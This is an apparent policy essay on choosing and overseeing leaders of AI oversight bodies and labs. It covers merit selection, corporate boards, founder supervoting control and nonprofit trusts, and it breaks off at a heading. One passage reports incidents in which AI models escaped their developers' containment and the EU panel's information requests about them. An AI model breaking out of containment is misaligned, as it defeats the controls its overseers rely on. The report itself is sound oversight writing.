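Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and its director is a civil servant. By law, departments must normally fill civil service jobs on merit after a fair and open competition. Ministers can say what they want from the job, but they can't give it to somebody the assessment panel rejected. The rules are looser for temporary appointments, and in September 2025 the institute got an interim director, formerly the chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Ministers were more directly involved in 2023, when the prime minister and the technology secretary chose the investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce that became the institute.

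The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, which carries some of the same risk as reporting to the White House. But the institute kept publishing. According to Transformer, the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic released with their main models in mid-2026 list several weaknesses that the institute found and none that CAISI found. Better selection can't fully explain this difference, because the institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

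The EU AI Office belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Its head has the rank of director. The Commission normally advertises posts at that level, senior officials interview and shortlist candidates, and the Commission's political leaders make the appointment. The first head, Lucilla Sioli, was a long-serving Commission official who already ran her department's work on AI. Lewis's findings support appointing this kind of candidate, who knows the organisation and is likely to stay. But a career official may never have worked on a frontier model, and would then have to rely on others to judge the technical evidence.

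| Body | Who makes the choice | Usual check on the choice | Recent or first head |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | The commerce secretary, with the White House able to intervene | None outside the executive branch | Acting head, an engineer who also runs NIST |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | The department, after a panel's assessment | Legal duty to appoint on merit | Interim head from GCHQ, appointed in 2025 |
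| AI Office (EU) | The Commission | Interviews and a shortlist by senior officials | Career official, appointed in 2024 |

Politicians have the final say, or close to it, in all three places. The British and European rules make a removal like Burns's less likely, because a selector who must justify a choice against published criteria can't easily reverse it on the grounds of where the candidate last worked. These rules offer less protection against a government that wants a bland candidate from the start.

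### Signs of failure

When observers can't see why a politician appointed someone, the easiest outcome to check is how long the appointee stayed. If a new director needs six months to learn the job, one who leaves after three never does it properly. One early exit may be bad luck, but several in a row suggest that the politician chooses carelessly or that no good director can work under the conditions.

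A vacancy is more informative when the selector has missed their own deadline. The Commerce Department said in July that Raman had already spent several weeks reviewing candidates, so a slow start can't explain why the post was still empty in November. Good candidates may have refused, or officials may have disagreed about whom to accept. An acting head isn't always a bad sign. Britain's interim director, for example, had very relevant experience.

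Experience takes more care to judge, because a distinguished career can be in the wrong field. Burns had first-hand knowledge of frontier models, Fall had managed government science, and Raman came from a university engineering school and had never held a federal job. The best candidate would probably combine Burns's knowledge with Fall's experience, but such people are rare. An appointee who has neither and who raised money for the party is more worrying.

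Unpublished findings are the hardest sign to check, since outsiders don't know what is missing. They can list the major models released in a year and count how many have a public assessment. They can also look at which results are still published. A testing centre that reported weaknesses in Chinese models but never in American ones might be protecting secrets or protecting American companies. The companies' own safety documents can reveal some unpublished findings, because a company that fixes a weakness often names whoever found it.

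## Merit selection by examination, commission or promotion

Merit selection fills posts by examination, expert assessment or record, judged against published criteria. It limits politicians' freedom to appoint whomever they like, including their friends, and gives the public some assurance that the person chosen can do the job.

### How the procedures work

In a competitive examination, an agency announces who may apply and what the exam will cover. All applicants take the same exam, examiners mark it, and the agency hires from among the top scorers, often on probation. Nearly 80% of countries choose some of their public employees this way, according to a count cited in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (Moreira and Pérez, 2021).

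England and Wales choose most judges through an independent commission, the Judicial Appointments Commission, which began work in 2006. Six of its 15 members, including the chair, are lay people, and most of the rest are judges or lawyers. The commission advertises a vacancy, shortlists candidates using written tests or a review of their applications, and interviews those on the shortlist. It must choose on merit and be satisfied that the person chosen is of good character. It then recommends one name for each vacancy to a minister or a senior judge, who can reject the name or ask the commission to reconsider, but must give reasons and can't substitute somebody else.

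Missouri gives its governor more choice. Since 1940, a commission has sent the governor three names for each vacancy on the state's highest courts. Its seven members are a judge, three lawyers elected by other lawyers and three non-lawyers appointed by the governor. If the governor doesn't choose within 60 days, the commission does. After the new judge has served at least a year, the public votes on whether to keep them, with no opposing candidate.

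An organisation can promote people according to how well they do on a result it can measure, such as sales or economic growth. This information is easy to get because it comes from work they have already done. But it is useful only if success in the old job predicts success in the new one.

### Comparisons between countries

Evans and Rauch (1999), in *Bureaucracy and Growth*, compared the main economic agencies of 35 developing countries, using information from 126 experts. They scored each country on how far these agencies hired on merit and offered predictable, rewarding careers. They named the measure the Weberianness Scale after the sociologist Max Weber, who had argued that such a bureaucracy helps capitalism grow. Countries with higher scores grew significantly faster between 1970 and 1990, after allowing for their initial income and education.

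Merit hiring may do more than keep out incompetent people. Officials who know they were hired for their ability may feel more loyalty to their colleagues' standards than those who owe the job to a relative. An official with a long career ahead also has more to lose by taking a bribe. The scale combines hiring with careers, so it can't show the effect of selection alone.

A second problem is that fast growth may help a country build a good civil service, or competent leaders may produce both. The experts could also have rated agencies more favorably in countries they knew were growing fast. Evans and Rauch raise this objection to earlier ratings by business consultants. Asking factual questions about hiring rules should reduce this bias but may not remove it.

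Cornell, Knutsen and Teorell later re-examined the question using data that go back to 1789 for some countries. According to Lund University, they concluded that earlier cross-country work had "vastly overstated" the link between this kind of bureaucracy and growth. They did not rule out a short-term effect, perhaps stronger in recent decades.

Dahlström, Lapuente and Teorell, in *The Merit of Meritocratization* (2012), compared 52 countries and found less corruption where governments hired officials on merit. Good pay, secure jobs and internal promotion made no significant difference. The researchers argue that politicians and officials with separate careers have different interests, so each has less reason to cover up for the other. This could plausibly explain why merit hiring might improve honesty even when nobody tests candidates for it. But the finding is a correlation, and honest exams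 are probably easier to run in countries that already have little corruption.

### Customs houses and post offices

The US Pendleton Act of 1883 provides better evidence, because it imposed exams on only some federal offices. Before the act, parties gave many federal jobs to their supporters, and a party that took the presidency often replaced its rival's appointees with its own.

Moreira and Pérez studied the Customs Service, which then collected more than half of federal revenue. Customs districts with at least 50 employees in 1883 had to use exams, while smaller ones did not. Using staff and financial records from 1871 to 1893, they compared how the two groups changed after the act. The groups had followed similar trends before the act. When they repeated the comparison using made-up size limits, they found no effect.

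The exams improved hiring. New recruits to posts that required an exam were 11 percentage points less likely to have come from unskilled work and 9 points more likely to have come from a profession. Turnover over two years was 27% lower, mainly because fewer employees left when the presidency changed parties. But the districts did not cut their spending, and they did not clearly raise more revenue. Revenue per dollar spent did not improve even over 20 years.

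One reason may be that the law exempted jobs below a certain salary. The share of staff in these jobs nearly doubled, and the people in them tended to have weaker backgrounds. The law also exempted the collector, who ran the district. Moreira and Pérez found some evidence that collectors affected results. Part of this evidence comes from what happened when a collector died in office, an approach Jones and Olken used with national leaders. In the published version, Moreira and Pérez (2024) say that not changing how collectors were appointed may have been a "missed opportunity".

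The reform did more good at the post office. Aneja and Xu (2024), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, used records from 1875 to 1901 to compare cities that the reform reached in two waves. Reformed post offices made fewer delivery errors and became more productive. The gains were largest in election years, when the reform reduced turnover most. Their 2023 draft covered over 2,300 cities, a far larger sample than the customs study had.

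Both studies found lower turnover, but it improved results only in the postal service. The type of work probably explains part of the difference. Experienced postal workers know the streets and the sorting routine, so keeping them soon prevents mistakes. Customs revenue depends heavily on import volume and the tariffs Congress sets, which clerks don't control. Better clerks may have processed goods faster or applied the tariffs more accurately, but Moreira and Pérez had no data on either. Few customs districts were large enough to need exams, so their study could also have missed a modest gain.

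The exemption of managers explains less of the difference, because postmasters were political appointees too. The growth of exempt low-paid jobs may explain more, if post offices had less room to add such jobs, but neither study settles this.

Much of the post office gains also seem to have come from keeping experienced people, rather than just hiring better ones. The other research that Moreira and Pérez review is mixed. Ornaghi found less crime in American cities whose police departments had merit systems, but her limited data on individual officers showed no change in qualifications or turnover, so it isn't clear what produced the improvement. The evidence of a selection effect is clearer in Mexico, where Estrada found that teachers hired by exam got better test results from their students than teachers chosen at the unions' discretion.

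An AI testing institute could easily repeat the customs houses' mistake by hiring engineers on merit while a politician chose the director for loyalty. It could also evade its own rules by filling more and more posts with temporary advisers hired without a competition. Xu told the American Economic Association that politicians need control over hiring and firing to carry out their plans, but can abuse it. Exempting a few advisers from competition to meet that need is reasonable, but the director's job is too important to fill by patronage.

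### Promotion on results

The leaders of China's Communist Party choose each province's party secretary and governor, and the most successful of these officials can rise to national office. Since economic reforms began in the late 1970s, observers have asked whether the party promotes the officials whose provinces grow fastest.

*Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) examined Chinese provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995 and found that faster economic growth made promotion more likely and removal less likely. Average growth over a leader's time in post mattered more than growth in any one year, which is sensible, since one year's growth may be mostly luck.

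Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*. They studied how members of the party's Central Committee rose in rank and found no sign that economic growth helped at any party congress of the reform period. Ties to top leaders, education and success in collecting revenue did help.

A third study suggests how both results could arise. *Political Selection in China* (Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim, 2015) used career histories to identify provincial leaders who had worked with one of the country's top politicians. Growth improved promotion chances more for these leaders than for others. Suppose fast growth adds ten percentage points to a connected leader's chance of promotion and nothing to anyone else's. The average effect is then five points if half the leaders are connected, but only two if a fifth are, and a study could easily miss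 an effect that small. The three studies also covered different groups and defined success differently, so connections may not explain the whole disagreement.

Jia and colleagues suggest that top politicians worry that an able subordinate might replace them, so they promote able people only when they can count on their loyalty. The same could happen inside an AI lab. A chief executive might promote only people with excellent results, and outsiders would see a capable management team but might not notice that nobody willing to challenge the chief executive had been promoted for several years.

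Promotion on results can also fail without favouritism. The Peter Principle is the half-joking idea that organisations keep promoting people until they reach a job they can't do. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) studied sales workers at 131 firms. The firms tended to promote their best salespeople, but among those promoted, the better sellers made worse managers, as measured by their subordinates' sales.

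This doesn't mean that selling well makes somebody a worse manager. A mediocre seller presumably needed other strengths to win promotion, while a star could get it on sales alone. People who had often shared credit for a sale with colleagues tended to become better managers, so the firms had better information than individual sales. They gave individual sales too much weight if their aim was to find good managers.

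Suppose a firm will promote one of ten salespeople to manager, and individual sales have a correlation of only 0.1 with management ability (the correlations here are invented). Promoting the top seller gains an average of 0.1 × 1.54 = 0.15 standard deviations of management ability and takes the best seller away from selling. Promoting the person with the best teamwork record, if its correlation is 0.3, gains 0.46. The firm might still promote the top seller to encourage everyone else to sell more, and Benson and colleagues accept that this could justify choosing a weaker manager.

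A lab that makes its best researcher head of safety testing may be choosing for the wrong skills. Both jobs require technical knowledge, but the head of testing spends much more time judging other people's evidence and telling colleagues that their model isn't ready. The lab would learn more from how candidates behaved the last time they had to delay something than from their research record.

### What merit procedures miss

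A general weakness of merit selection is that assessors give most weight to whatever they can score, such as economic growth or sales. China's growth figures left out much of the cost of pollution and debt, and local officials helped produce them. In AI, degrees and published papers are easy to count, but a researcher who spent five years on security at a lab might have few papers because the lab kept the work secret. Candidates also adapt to the criteria, so paper counts become a worse measure of ability as more people try to raise theirs.

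A good assessment would include a task from the actual job, such as finding the flaws in a safety test. American customs exams did something similar by testing practical knowledge instead of academic learning, but they still favoured some groups. Moreira and Pérez found in *Who Benefits from Meritocracy?* that the Pendleton Act brought in more "educated outsiders", people with good schooling but few connections, and reduced the share of employees from poorer backgrounds.

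Commissions can weigh things an exam leaves out, but members may recognise merit most easily in people like themselves. In England and Wales, solicitors who apply to become judges have long succeeded less often than barristers, the lawyers who specialise in arguing cases in court. This may be partly because barristers have more relevant experience, since they spend more time in front of judges, but it may also depend on who decides which experience is relevant. Outsiders can't easily separate the two explanations, and the commissioners may not be able to either.

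Commissions still have a fairly good record. Ash and MacLeod found that judges chosen through them wrote opinions that were cited more often than those of judges chosen in partisan elections. But the citations came from other judges, who may value the same qualities as the commissions. For an AI post, a commission of academics might undervalue practical experience, and one full of former lab employees might be too comfortable with how labs work. Including both should help, as should including people from other dangerous industries. The commission could also publish how many applicants of each background reached each stage, so that others could spot a pattern and ask about it.

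None of the three procedures directly tests integrity. An exam measures knowledge, and the Indian dice experiment suggests that it would not screen out cheats. Promotion on results may help dishonest people if they can exaggerate their results. Commissions usually look for evidence of past misconduct, but a dishonest person who has never faced much temptation will have left none. Merit selection may reduce corruption mainly by ensuring that appointees owe no one a favour, which does not stop people who are dishonest for their own reasons.

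### The EU's panel of AI experts

The EU has tried a version of merit selection for AI. Under its AI Act, which sets rules for companies' models, a panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. The European Commission accepted applications from June to September 2025. It appointed the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

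The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to have a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of scientific impact, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, including model testing, cyberattacks and the loss of control over AI. They submitted a CV, up to two pages on their motivation, and a declaration of interests. The call mentions no exam, practical task or interview, so the Commission seems to have chosen mostly on paper credentials. That is a reasonable way to pick 60 part-time advisers, but it favors people with visible careers.

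Geography also affected the choice. The panel must have one to three nationals of each EU country and of close partners Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, as long as suitable people apply and the panel covers the necessary subjects. These countries' nationals must hold at least four-fifths of the seats. The European Commission lists 49 members from them and 11 from elsewhere, one below the limit. Most members work at universities. The quota probably excluded some strong candidates, since most frontier AI labs are outside Europe. But a panel of 60 can include a few weaker members without much harm, and the quota may make governments more willing to trust the panel's advice.

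The panel nevertheless has some well-known members, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton both used to work at OpenAI. The rules allow former employees because they forbid only current ties. A member can't work for any AI provider while on the panel, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must declare jobs, advisory roles and research funding from the past five years, along with current investments and relevant interests of close family. The Commission publishes the declarations and can dismiss a member who breaks the rules. These rules keep a good deal of expertise that a ban on former employees would exclude, but they leave the Commission to decide how much an old job or a shareholding matters.

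The panel's powers are modest. The strongest is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office that a model may pose a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the law's most strictly regulated class. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission "may" investigate after an alert but does not have to. The table follows the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

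| What the panel can do | Support it needs | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a qualified alert | A majority of members, or 31 of 60 | The AI Office decides within two weeks whether to act, and may close the alert |
| Ask the Commission to demand information from a company | A third of members, or 20 of 60, for an assigned task | The AI Office decides within two weeks, and may refuse with reasons |
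| Hold a hearing with outside groups | A request from three members and the chair's agreement | The AI Office and the Commission's research centre organise it and publish the conclusions |

The AI Office can also ask for more details, and the two weeks start only once it has them. The majority rule counts all members, not just those who vote, so if 45 of the 60 took part, an alert would need 31 of the 45 votes, or 69%. The regulation allows the panel to ease this by adopting a rule that counts silence as consent.

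The panel is more independent of the companies than of the Commission. By law, members may not take instructions from anyone. But the Commission chose them, appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation, and decides who works on which task. It can also renew their two-year terms or let them lapse. Members are paid for leading or contributing to tasks that the AI Office requests, but not for preparing an alert on their own initiative. Busy members therefore have little financial incentive to prepare an alert that the Commission may not want, although most presumably care about more than the fee.

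In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for a year, until its own enforcement powers began in August 2026. Because selection was slow, the panel existed for only the last two months of that year. The enforcement powers allow the Commission to demand access to frontier models, but its evaluation unit had just 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The panel's 60 part-time outside experts are therefore a substantial addition.

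The panel's most visible work so far concerns incidents in which AI models escaped their developers' controls. It held a special meeting about them on 9 October 2026 and then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission asked the companies to report every case in which a model had broken out of containment, and to say whether it had affected the EU and what they had changed since. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, mentions no qualified alert.

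Good questions are a useful contribution, and it is much too early to judge the panel by whether it has issued an alert. The next step depends on the Commission. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), campaign groups and researchers urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market. They also wanted the EU to check companies' claims itself, and many of the panel's members could help with that if the AI Office asked them.

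## Company boards and controlling founders

A company's board has much more freedom in choosing a chief executive than commissions have in selecting judges. When a chief executive leaves, a few directors usually decide what the company needs next and interview candidates from inside and outside the company, often with help from a search firm. The full board then votes. It reviews the new chief executive's work and can normally dismiss them for any reason or none.

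Shareholders elect the directors, but a committee of the existing board usually picks the nominees, who seldom face rivals. Without a large shareholder to object, the sitting directors come close to choosing new directors themselves.

### Whom boards hire

Cziraki and Jenter (2020), in *The Market for CEOs*, traced the careers of everyone who became chief executive of a large American company in the S&P 500 between 1993 and 2012. The companies promoted 72% of them from within, and another 8.4% were the company's former executives or its current or former directors. Of the remaining 19.6%, just over half had worked with at least one of the directors who hired them, compared with 3% of a matched group of alternative candidates. Only about 9% of the new chief executives therefore came from outside the company and had not worked with any of the directors who hired them.

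The boards hired the chief executive of another company only 3.2% of the time, typically from a firm a third or a quarter of the size. Outsiders cost about $1.5 million more than insiders in their first full year, which is too little to explain the boards' preference for insiders at companies of this size. Cziraki told Macdonald (2021) that directors often begin a search wanting somebody original but become cautious when two or three names remain, because they get a lot of blame for a bad choice and little credit for a good one.

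Choosing familiar people can still make sense, because directors know more about them. In the earlier example, choosing the top scorer out of ten gained 0.62 standard deviations of competence. A board choosing among three insiders would gain 0.59 if years of working with them raised the correlation between assessed and true competence from 0.4 to 0.7. The 0.7 is a guess, but a small pool does little harm if the board knows the candidates very well.

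Some evidence suggests that boards use inside knowledge when they hire chief executives. Kotter and Larkin, in *Do Insiders Hire CEOs with High Managerial Talent?*, found that boards with an inside director, normally one of the company's own executives, hired people with stronger records as managers. When a 2002 law made some American companies add independent directors, insiders lost influence and the companies hired less able chief executives. Hiring an outsider who has worked with a director seems less useful. UNSW BusinessThink's *Boardroom connections* reports that in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, these hires brought shareholders no better returns than outsiders with no such connection. They did better in continental Europe, where companies disclose less about executives' backgrounds.

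AI labs keep much of their work secret, so inside knowledge should be valuable there too. But the inside directors who have it are usually part of the current management and may prefer a successor who won't question their decisions.

In *Are CEOs Different?*, Kaplan and Sorensen (2021) studied 2,603 assessments of candidates for top management posts. Each assessment covered 30 characteristics, but four factors explained more than half of the variation. One was general ability, and the other three were scales running from interpersonal skills to execution (getting things done), from analytical ability to charisma, and from managerial to strategic strengths. Companies were more likely to hire candidates with greater general ability and stronger interpersonal skills. Because interpersonal skills and execution are at opposite ends of the same scale, a board that favours one tends to get less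 of the other.

An interview shows directors much more about how well a candidate for chief executive of a lab would get on with them than about whether the candidate would tell them bad news. Getting on with people still matters, because the chief executive has to work with staff, investors and governments.

### When boards dismiss

Large American companies force out only about 3% of their chief executives in a typical year. Taylor (2010), in *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, doubts that nearly all the others deserve to stay. In Taylor's model, directors learn about a chief executive's ability from the company's results and dismiss the person when a replacement seems worth the cost. The model matches the low rate of dismissals only if directors behave as though replacing a chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million.

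Most of the cost that directors see in replacing a chief executive is what Taylor calls entrenchment, which directors feel but shareholders don't, such as the loss of a friendship. The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011) gives Taylor's averages as $300 million in direct costs, such as severance pay, and $1 billion in entrenchment. Suppose directors expect a successor to be worth $1 billion more to shareholders than the current chief executive. Shareholders would gain $700 million from the change, but directors who feel a cost of $1.3 billion will not make it. Taylor estimates that shareholder value would rise by 3% if the perceived cost disappeared. That estimate depends on the model, and directors may know good things about a chief executive that don't appear in the company's results.

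Directors also have their own careers to think about. von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid (2023) found that shareholders withheld many more votes from outside directors linked to a forced dismissal when they stood for re-election, and that the effect lasted.

When boards do dismiss chief executives, it is partly for bad luck. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, examined 3,365 departures between 1993 and 2009. Boards were twice as likely to force out their chief executive when their industry's performance was at the 10th percentile as when it was at the 90th. Chief executives can't control how their industry performs, and under standard theory boards should allow for that when judging them. Some of these dismissals were probably still sensible, because a slump may expose weaknesses that good times hide. Failing to allow for industry performance also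 protects weak leaders during a boom, and most AI labs have been in one.

*Governance and CEO Turnover* (Fisman et al., 2014) finds that protecting a board from shareholders can improve its decisions about whom to fire, so more shareholder pressure may not help. The paper distinguishes this from protecting the chief executive from the board. Directors who have less to fear from angry investors can presumably take more time to work out whether the chief executive was at fault.

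A board's willingness to act also depends on who appointed its members. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measured the share of directors who had joined after the chief executive took office. As this share rose, dismissals depended less on performance, and chief executives earned more without their pay becoming much more closely tied to results. The usual measure of independence does not account for when directors joined. If eight of ten directors are formally independent but six of the eight joined under the current chief executive, only two are independent in the stricter sense. The study found that the stricter measure was a better guide to how well a board monitors.

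A founder who has always been chief executive has served longer than every other director, so none of them count as independent under the stricter measure. This applies to Mark Zuckerberg's board at Meta and Elon Musk's at SpaceX, though it is harsh on any directors who are prepared to object. Directors may also want to work for the person they oversee. For example, Dina Powell McCormick moved from Meta's board into its management, according to Meta (2026). Such a move can be proper, but a director who hopes for one has a reason not to annoy the chief executive.

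### How much fraud boards miss

Boards are supposed to keep dishonest people out of management, or at least notice them. Counting exposed frauds can't show how often boards fail at this, because nobody knows how many frauds stay hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that number using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. About a fifth of large listed American companies used Andersen in 2001. After the Enron scandal, these companies had to find new auditors, and journalists, regulators and investors examined them much more closely than other companies.

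Dyck and colleagues looked at frauds that began before the scandal, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them. If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, and the scrutiny exposed all their frauds, then

share of fraud detected in normal times = rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate at Andersen's former clients

The best estimate is that about one-third of corporate frauds come to light, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. If roughly 3.3% of large companies are committing frauds that will eventually come to light, then about 10% (3.3% / 0.33) are committing fraud in any one year, with a confidence interval from 7% to 14%. A much larger share, 41%, misstate their accounts in some way beyond clerical error.

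The scrutiny probably missed some frauds, which would make the true rate higher than this estimate. The estimate would be too high if Andersen's clients were unusually dishonest, but earlier comparisons of similar companies found no such difference. The frauds are also only alleged, because the companies settled out of court and nobody proved that they meant to deceive. The data come from around 2000, before stricter accounting laws had taken full effect.

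Other managers can commit fraud too, so the result doesn't mean that one chief executive in ten is dishonest. But all these companies had boards, and securities fraud mainly deceives investors, whom directors are supposed to protect. Directors would probably be even less likely to notice, or to mind, if a lab misled the public about a model's risks.

### Founders whom nobody can outvote

Supervoting shares can put a founder beyond the reach of the board. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *s* of a company in shares with ten votes each, while everybody else's shares have one vote each. The founder's share of the votes is

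10*s* / (1 + 9*s*)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder has half the votes with 1/11 of the shares, and so can control the company while owning about 9% of it. With 13%, the founder has 60% of the votes.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, owns 13% of the company but controls 61% of the votes (Gioino, 2026, *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*). A Californian wealth tax threatened this control, because he might have had to sell shares to pay a bill of about $12 billion. In October 2026 Meta responded by creating a class of non-voting shares, which he can sell instead. The company can also issue shares to buy other firms or recruit AI researchers without weakening his control (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*).

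Musk's hold on SpaceX, which took over his AI company xAI in February 2026, is stronger. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his share of the votes after its June public offering at about 82.4%. His ten-vote shares alone also let him elect a majority of the board. An August filing showed that his share of the votes had stayed above 82%, according to a Reuters report carried by WDEZ. The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026) reported that his economic stake was 48.4% on 30 June.

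SpaceX's rules also give Musk a veto over his removal as chief executive, because it depends on his own votes. Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* quotes Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, who called this uncommon. A controlling shareholder who objects to a dismissal normally has to replace the board. In early 2024 Musk had asked for much less at his car company, Tesla, where he wanted about 25% of the votes, "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned", according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026).

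Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, hold supervoting shares in its parent company, Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. In recent years they have together had slightly more than half of the votes, so they can replace the board if they agree to. But they stopped running Alphabet in 2019, when Sundar Pichai, a long-serving Google manager, became chief executive, so they are now judging his work instead of their own. At Anthropic, by contrast, the controlling founders include the chief executive.

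### Heirs and ageing founders

A controlling founder can also choose a successor, and may prefer a relative. A relative might know the business well and care more about its distant future, but the founder would be choosing from a very small pool. Comparing profits at family-run and other companies wouldn't settle whether those advantages outweigh the smaller pool, since families may keep running a company when its prospects are already unusual.

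Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2006), in *Inside the Family Firm*, got around this problem by comparing companies according to the sex of the departing chief executive's first child. They studied 5,334 changes of chief executive at Danish companies between 1994 and 2002. A family member took over at 29.4% of companies when the first child was a girl and at 39% when it was a boy. Because a child's sex is random, the two groups of companies should otherwise be alike, and they were similar in size, age and profitability beforehand.

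The first child's sex changed the choice at only 9.6% of companies, so the researchers could estimate a family successor's effect by dividing the difference in profitability between the two groups by 0.096. For example, a difference of 0.4 percentage points would imply an effect of about four points. Bennedsen and colleagues concluded that choosing a family member reduced operating profit, as a percentage of the company's assets, by at least four points. This estimate applies to families whose choice depended on their first child's sex, and other families may choose better successors.

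The damage was especially large in fast-growing industries and those with highly skilled workers. Companies with an outside chief executive did better even when the previous chief executive's family stayed on the board. This is a point in favor of Alphabet's arrangement, in which the founders keep control but someone else runs the company. No major lab has passed to a founder's child, but a founder who chose an old friend for personal reasons would be picking from an equally small pool.

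A founder who stays can also become a problem. Founders usually know their company and its technology better than any investor does at first. That advantage may shrink as the company and the technology change, but supervoting shares still give the founder the same voting power.

The finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg, found that technology companies with multiple classes of shares carrying unequal votes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market. Those with a single class trailed comparable stocks by 2.4 points. The extra votes may not have caused this difference, because the founders of the most promising companies are best placed to insist on them.

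Three years is also too short to reveal a founder who has lost touch. CII (2026), an association of large investors such as pension funds, argues that unequal voting rights tend to entrench managers and reduce shareholder value over time. In a letter to SpaceX, it called for shares with extra votes to become ordinary shares within seven years of a company's listing, unless the holders of each class vote for an extension. SpaceX's extra-vote shares have no time limit. Alphabet's founders have kept theirs for the 22 years since Google listed, and Zuckerberg has kept his for the 14 years since Meta listed. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, counts Alphabet's founders among those whose decade-long bets succeeded, but says that many other companies with such shares entrenched failure.

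### Would founder control make AI safer?

A founder with most of the votes can hold back a profitable model even if every other shareholder objects. An ordinary board would find this much harder, because it chooses and judges a chief executive mainly by what shareholders gain. It considers harm to other people only if that harm also costs the company money, or if the law or the company's charter requires it to.

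Suppose releasing a model would earn a company $5 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. If the harm occurred, lawsuits and lost customers would cost the company $100 billion, and other people would bear the rest. The expected cost to the company is $1 billion, so its shareholders would gain $4 billion on average and the board has a financial reason to go ahead. The expected harm to everyone is $10 billion, twice what the release would earn.

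Votes at Meta's annual meeting in May 2026 suggest that investors think mostly about their own position. A proposal against the company's unequal voting rights got 26.5% of the votes, according to the newsletter *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, at least two-thirds of the other votes were in favour. On the same assumption, a proposal for oversight of how Meta uses data in AI got roughly a quarter of the other votes, and one linking executives' pay to child safety got about a tenth. Some investors may have cared about data use or child safety but disliked the proposed solutions.

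Founder control also protects a company from short-term swings in investor sentiment. SpaceX's shares fell by nearly 33% before the end of July, then rose 30% in the first part of August. A nervous board might have dismissed someone over the fall just before the shares recovered much of the loss.

However, a controlling founder is often the largest investor too. Musk's stake in SpaceX was worth more than $900 billion in August, so a delay that cut the share price by 1% would have cost him $9 billion. His votes would protect a cautious decision from other shareholders if he wanted to make one, but he has a bigger financial interest than any of them in a quick release.

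Founder control also protects reckless decisions. If a controlling founder becomes careless or dishonest, directors who object risk losing their seats, and other shareholders can't outvote the founder. At SpaceX, shareholders can't bring class actions and must take disputes to private arbitration, according to To Vima's *SpaceX IPO is designed to keep Musk in absolute control*. Their remaining option is to sell their shares, which leaves the founder in charge. Employees can resign and governments can intervene, but neither can appoint a better chief executive.

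Whether control is worth this risk depends on who would otherwise make the final decision. Let *q* be the chance that the founder is cautious when caution is right. Suppose that without founder control, somebody else would overrule a cautious founder with probability *a* and correct a reckless one with probability *b*. With founder control, the chance of a cautious decision is simply *q*. Without it, the chance is

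*q* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*) × *b*

Founder control is safer when *q* is greater than *b* / (*a* + *b*). The table applies this to three invented cases.

| Who could overrule the founder | Chance of overruling caution (*a*) | Chance of correcting recklessness (*b*) | Founder control is safer if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors who want quick returns | 0.5 | 0.1 | 17% |
| A board equally likely to do either | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% |
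| A body responsible for safety | 0.1 | 0.5 | 83% |

Even a fairly unreliable founder may be safer than a board answering to impatient investors, but founders need to be very reliable to justify absolute control when the alternative is a competent body with a duty to protect the public. The formula treats all reckless decisions as equally bad. This probably makes founder control look safer than it is, since the worst founders could do far more damage than the others and nobody could stop them from doing it again.

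This also complicates the case for CII's seven-year limit. Ending a founder's extra votes would let investors correct bad commercial decisions, which would clearly improve most companies. At an AI lab, it would also let people who mainly want returns choose the directors. A time limit would do more for safety if, before the founder's extra votes ended, the law made the company pay for more of the harm it causes, or the company's charter let a person or body with a duty to the public choose some of the directors.

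## Trusts and nonprofit boards above AI companies

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which sits above Anthropic's board, and the OpenAI Foundation, which sits above OpenAI's, are both self-perpetuating, meaning their sitting members choose new members. Many universities and charities work this way. The arrangement provides continuity, and nobody can take over such a body by buying shares or winning an election. But if the members start to choose badly, outsiders can't easily correct them.

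### Anthropic's share classes

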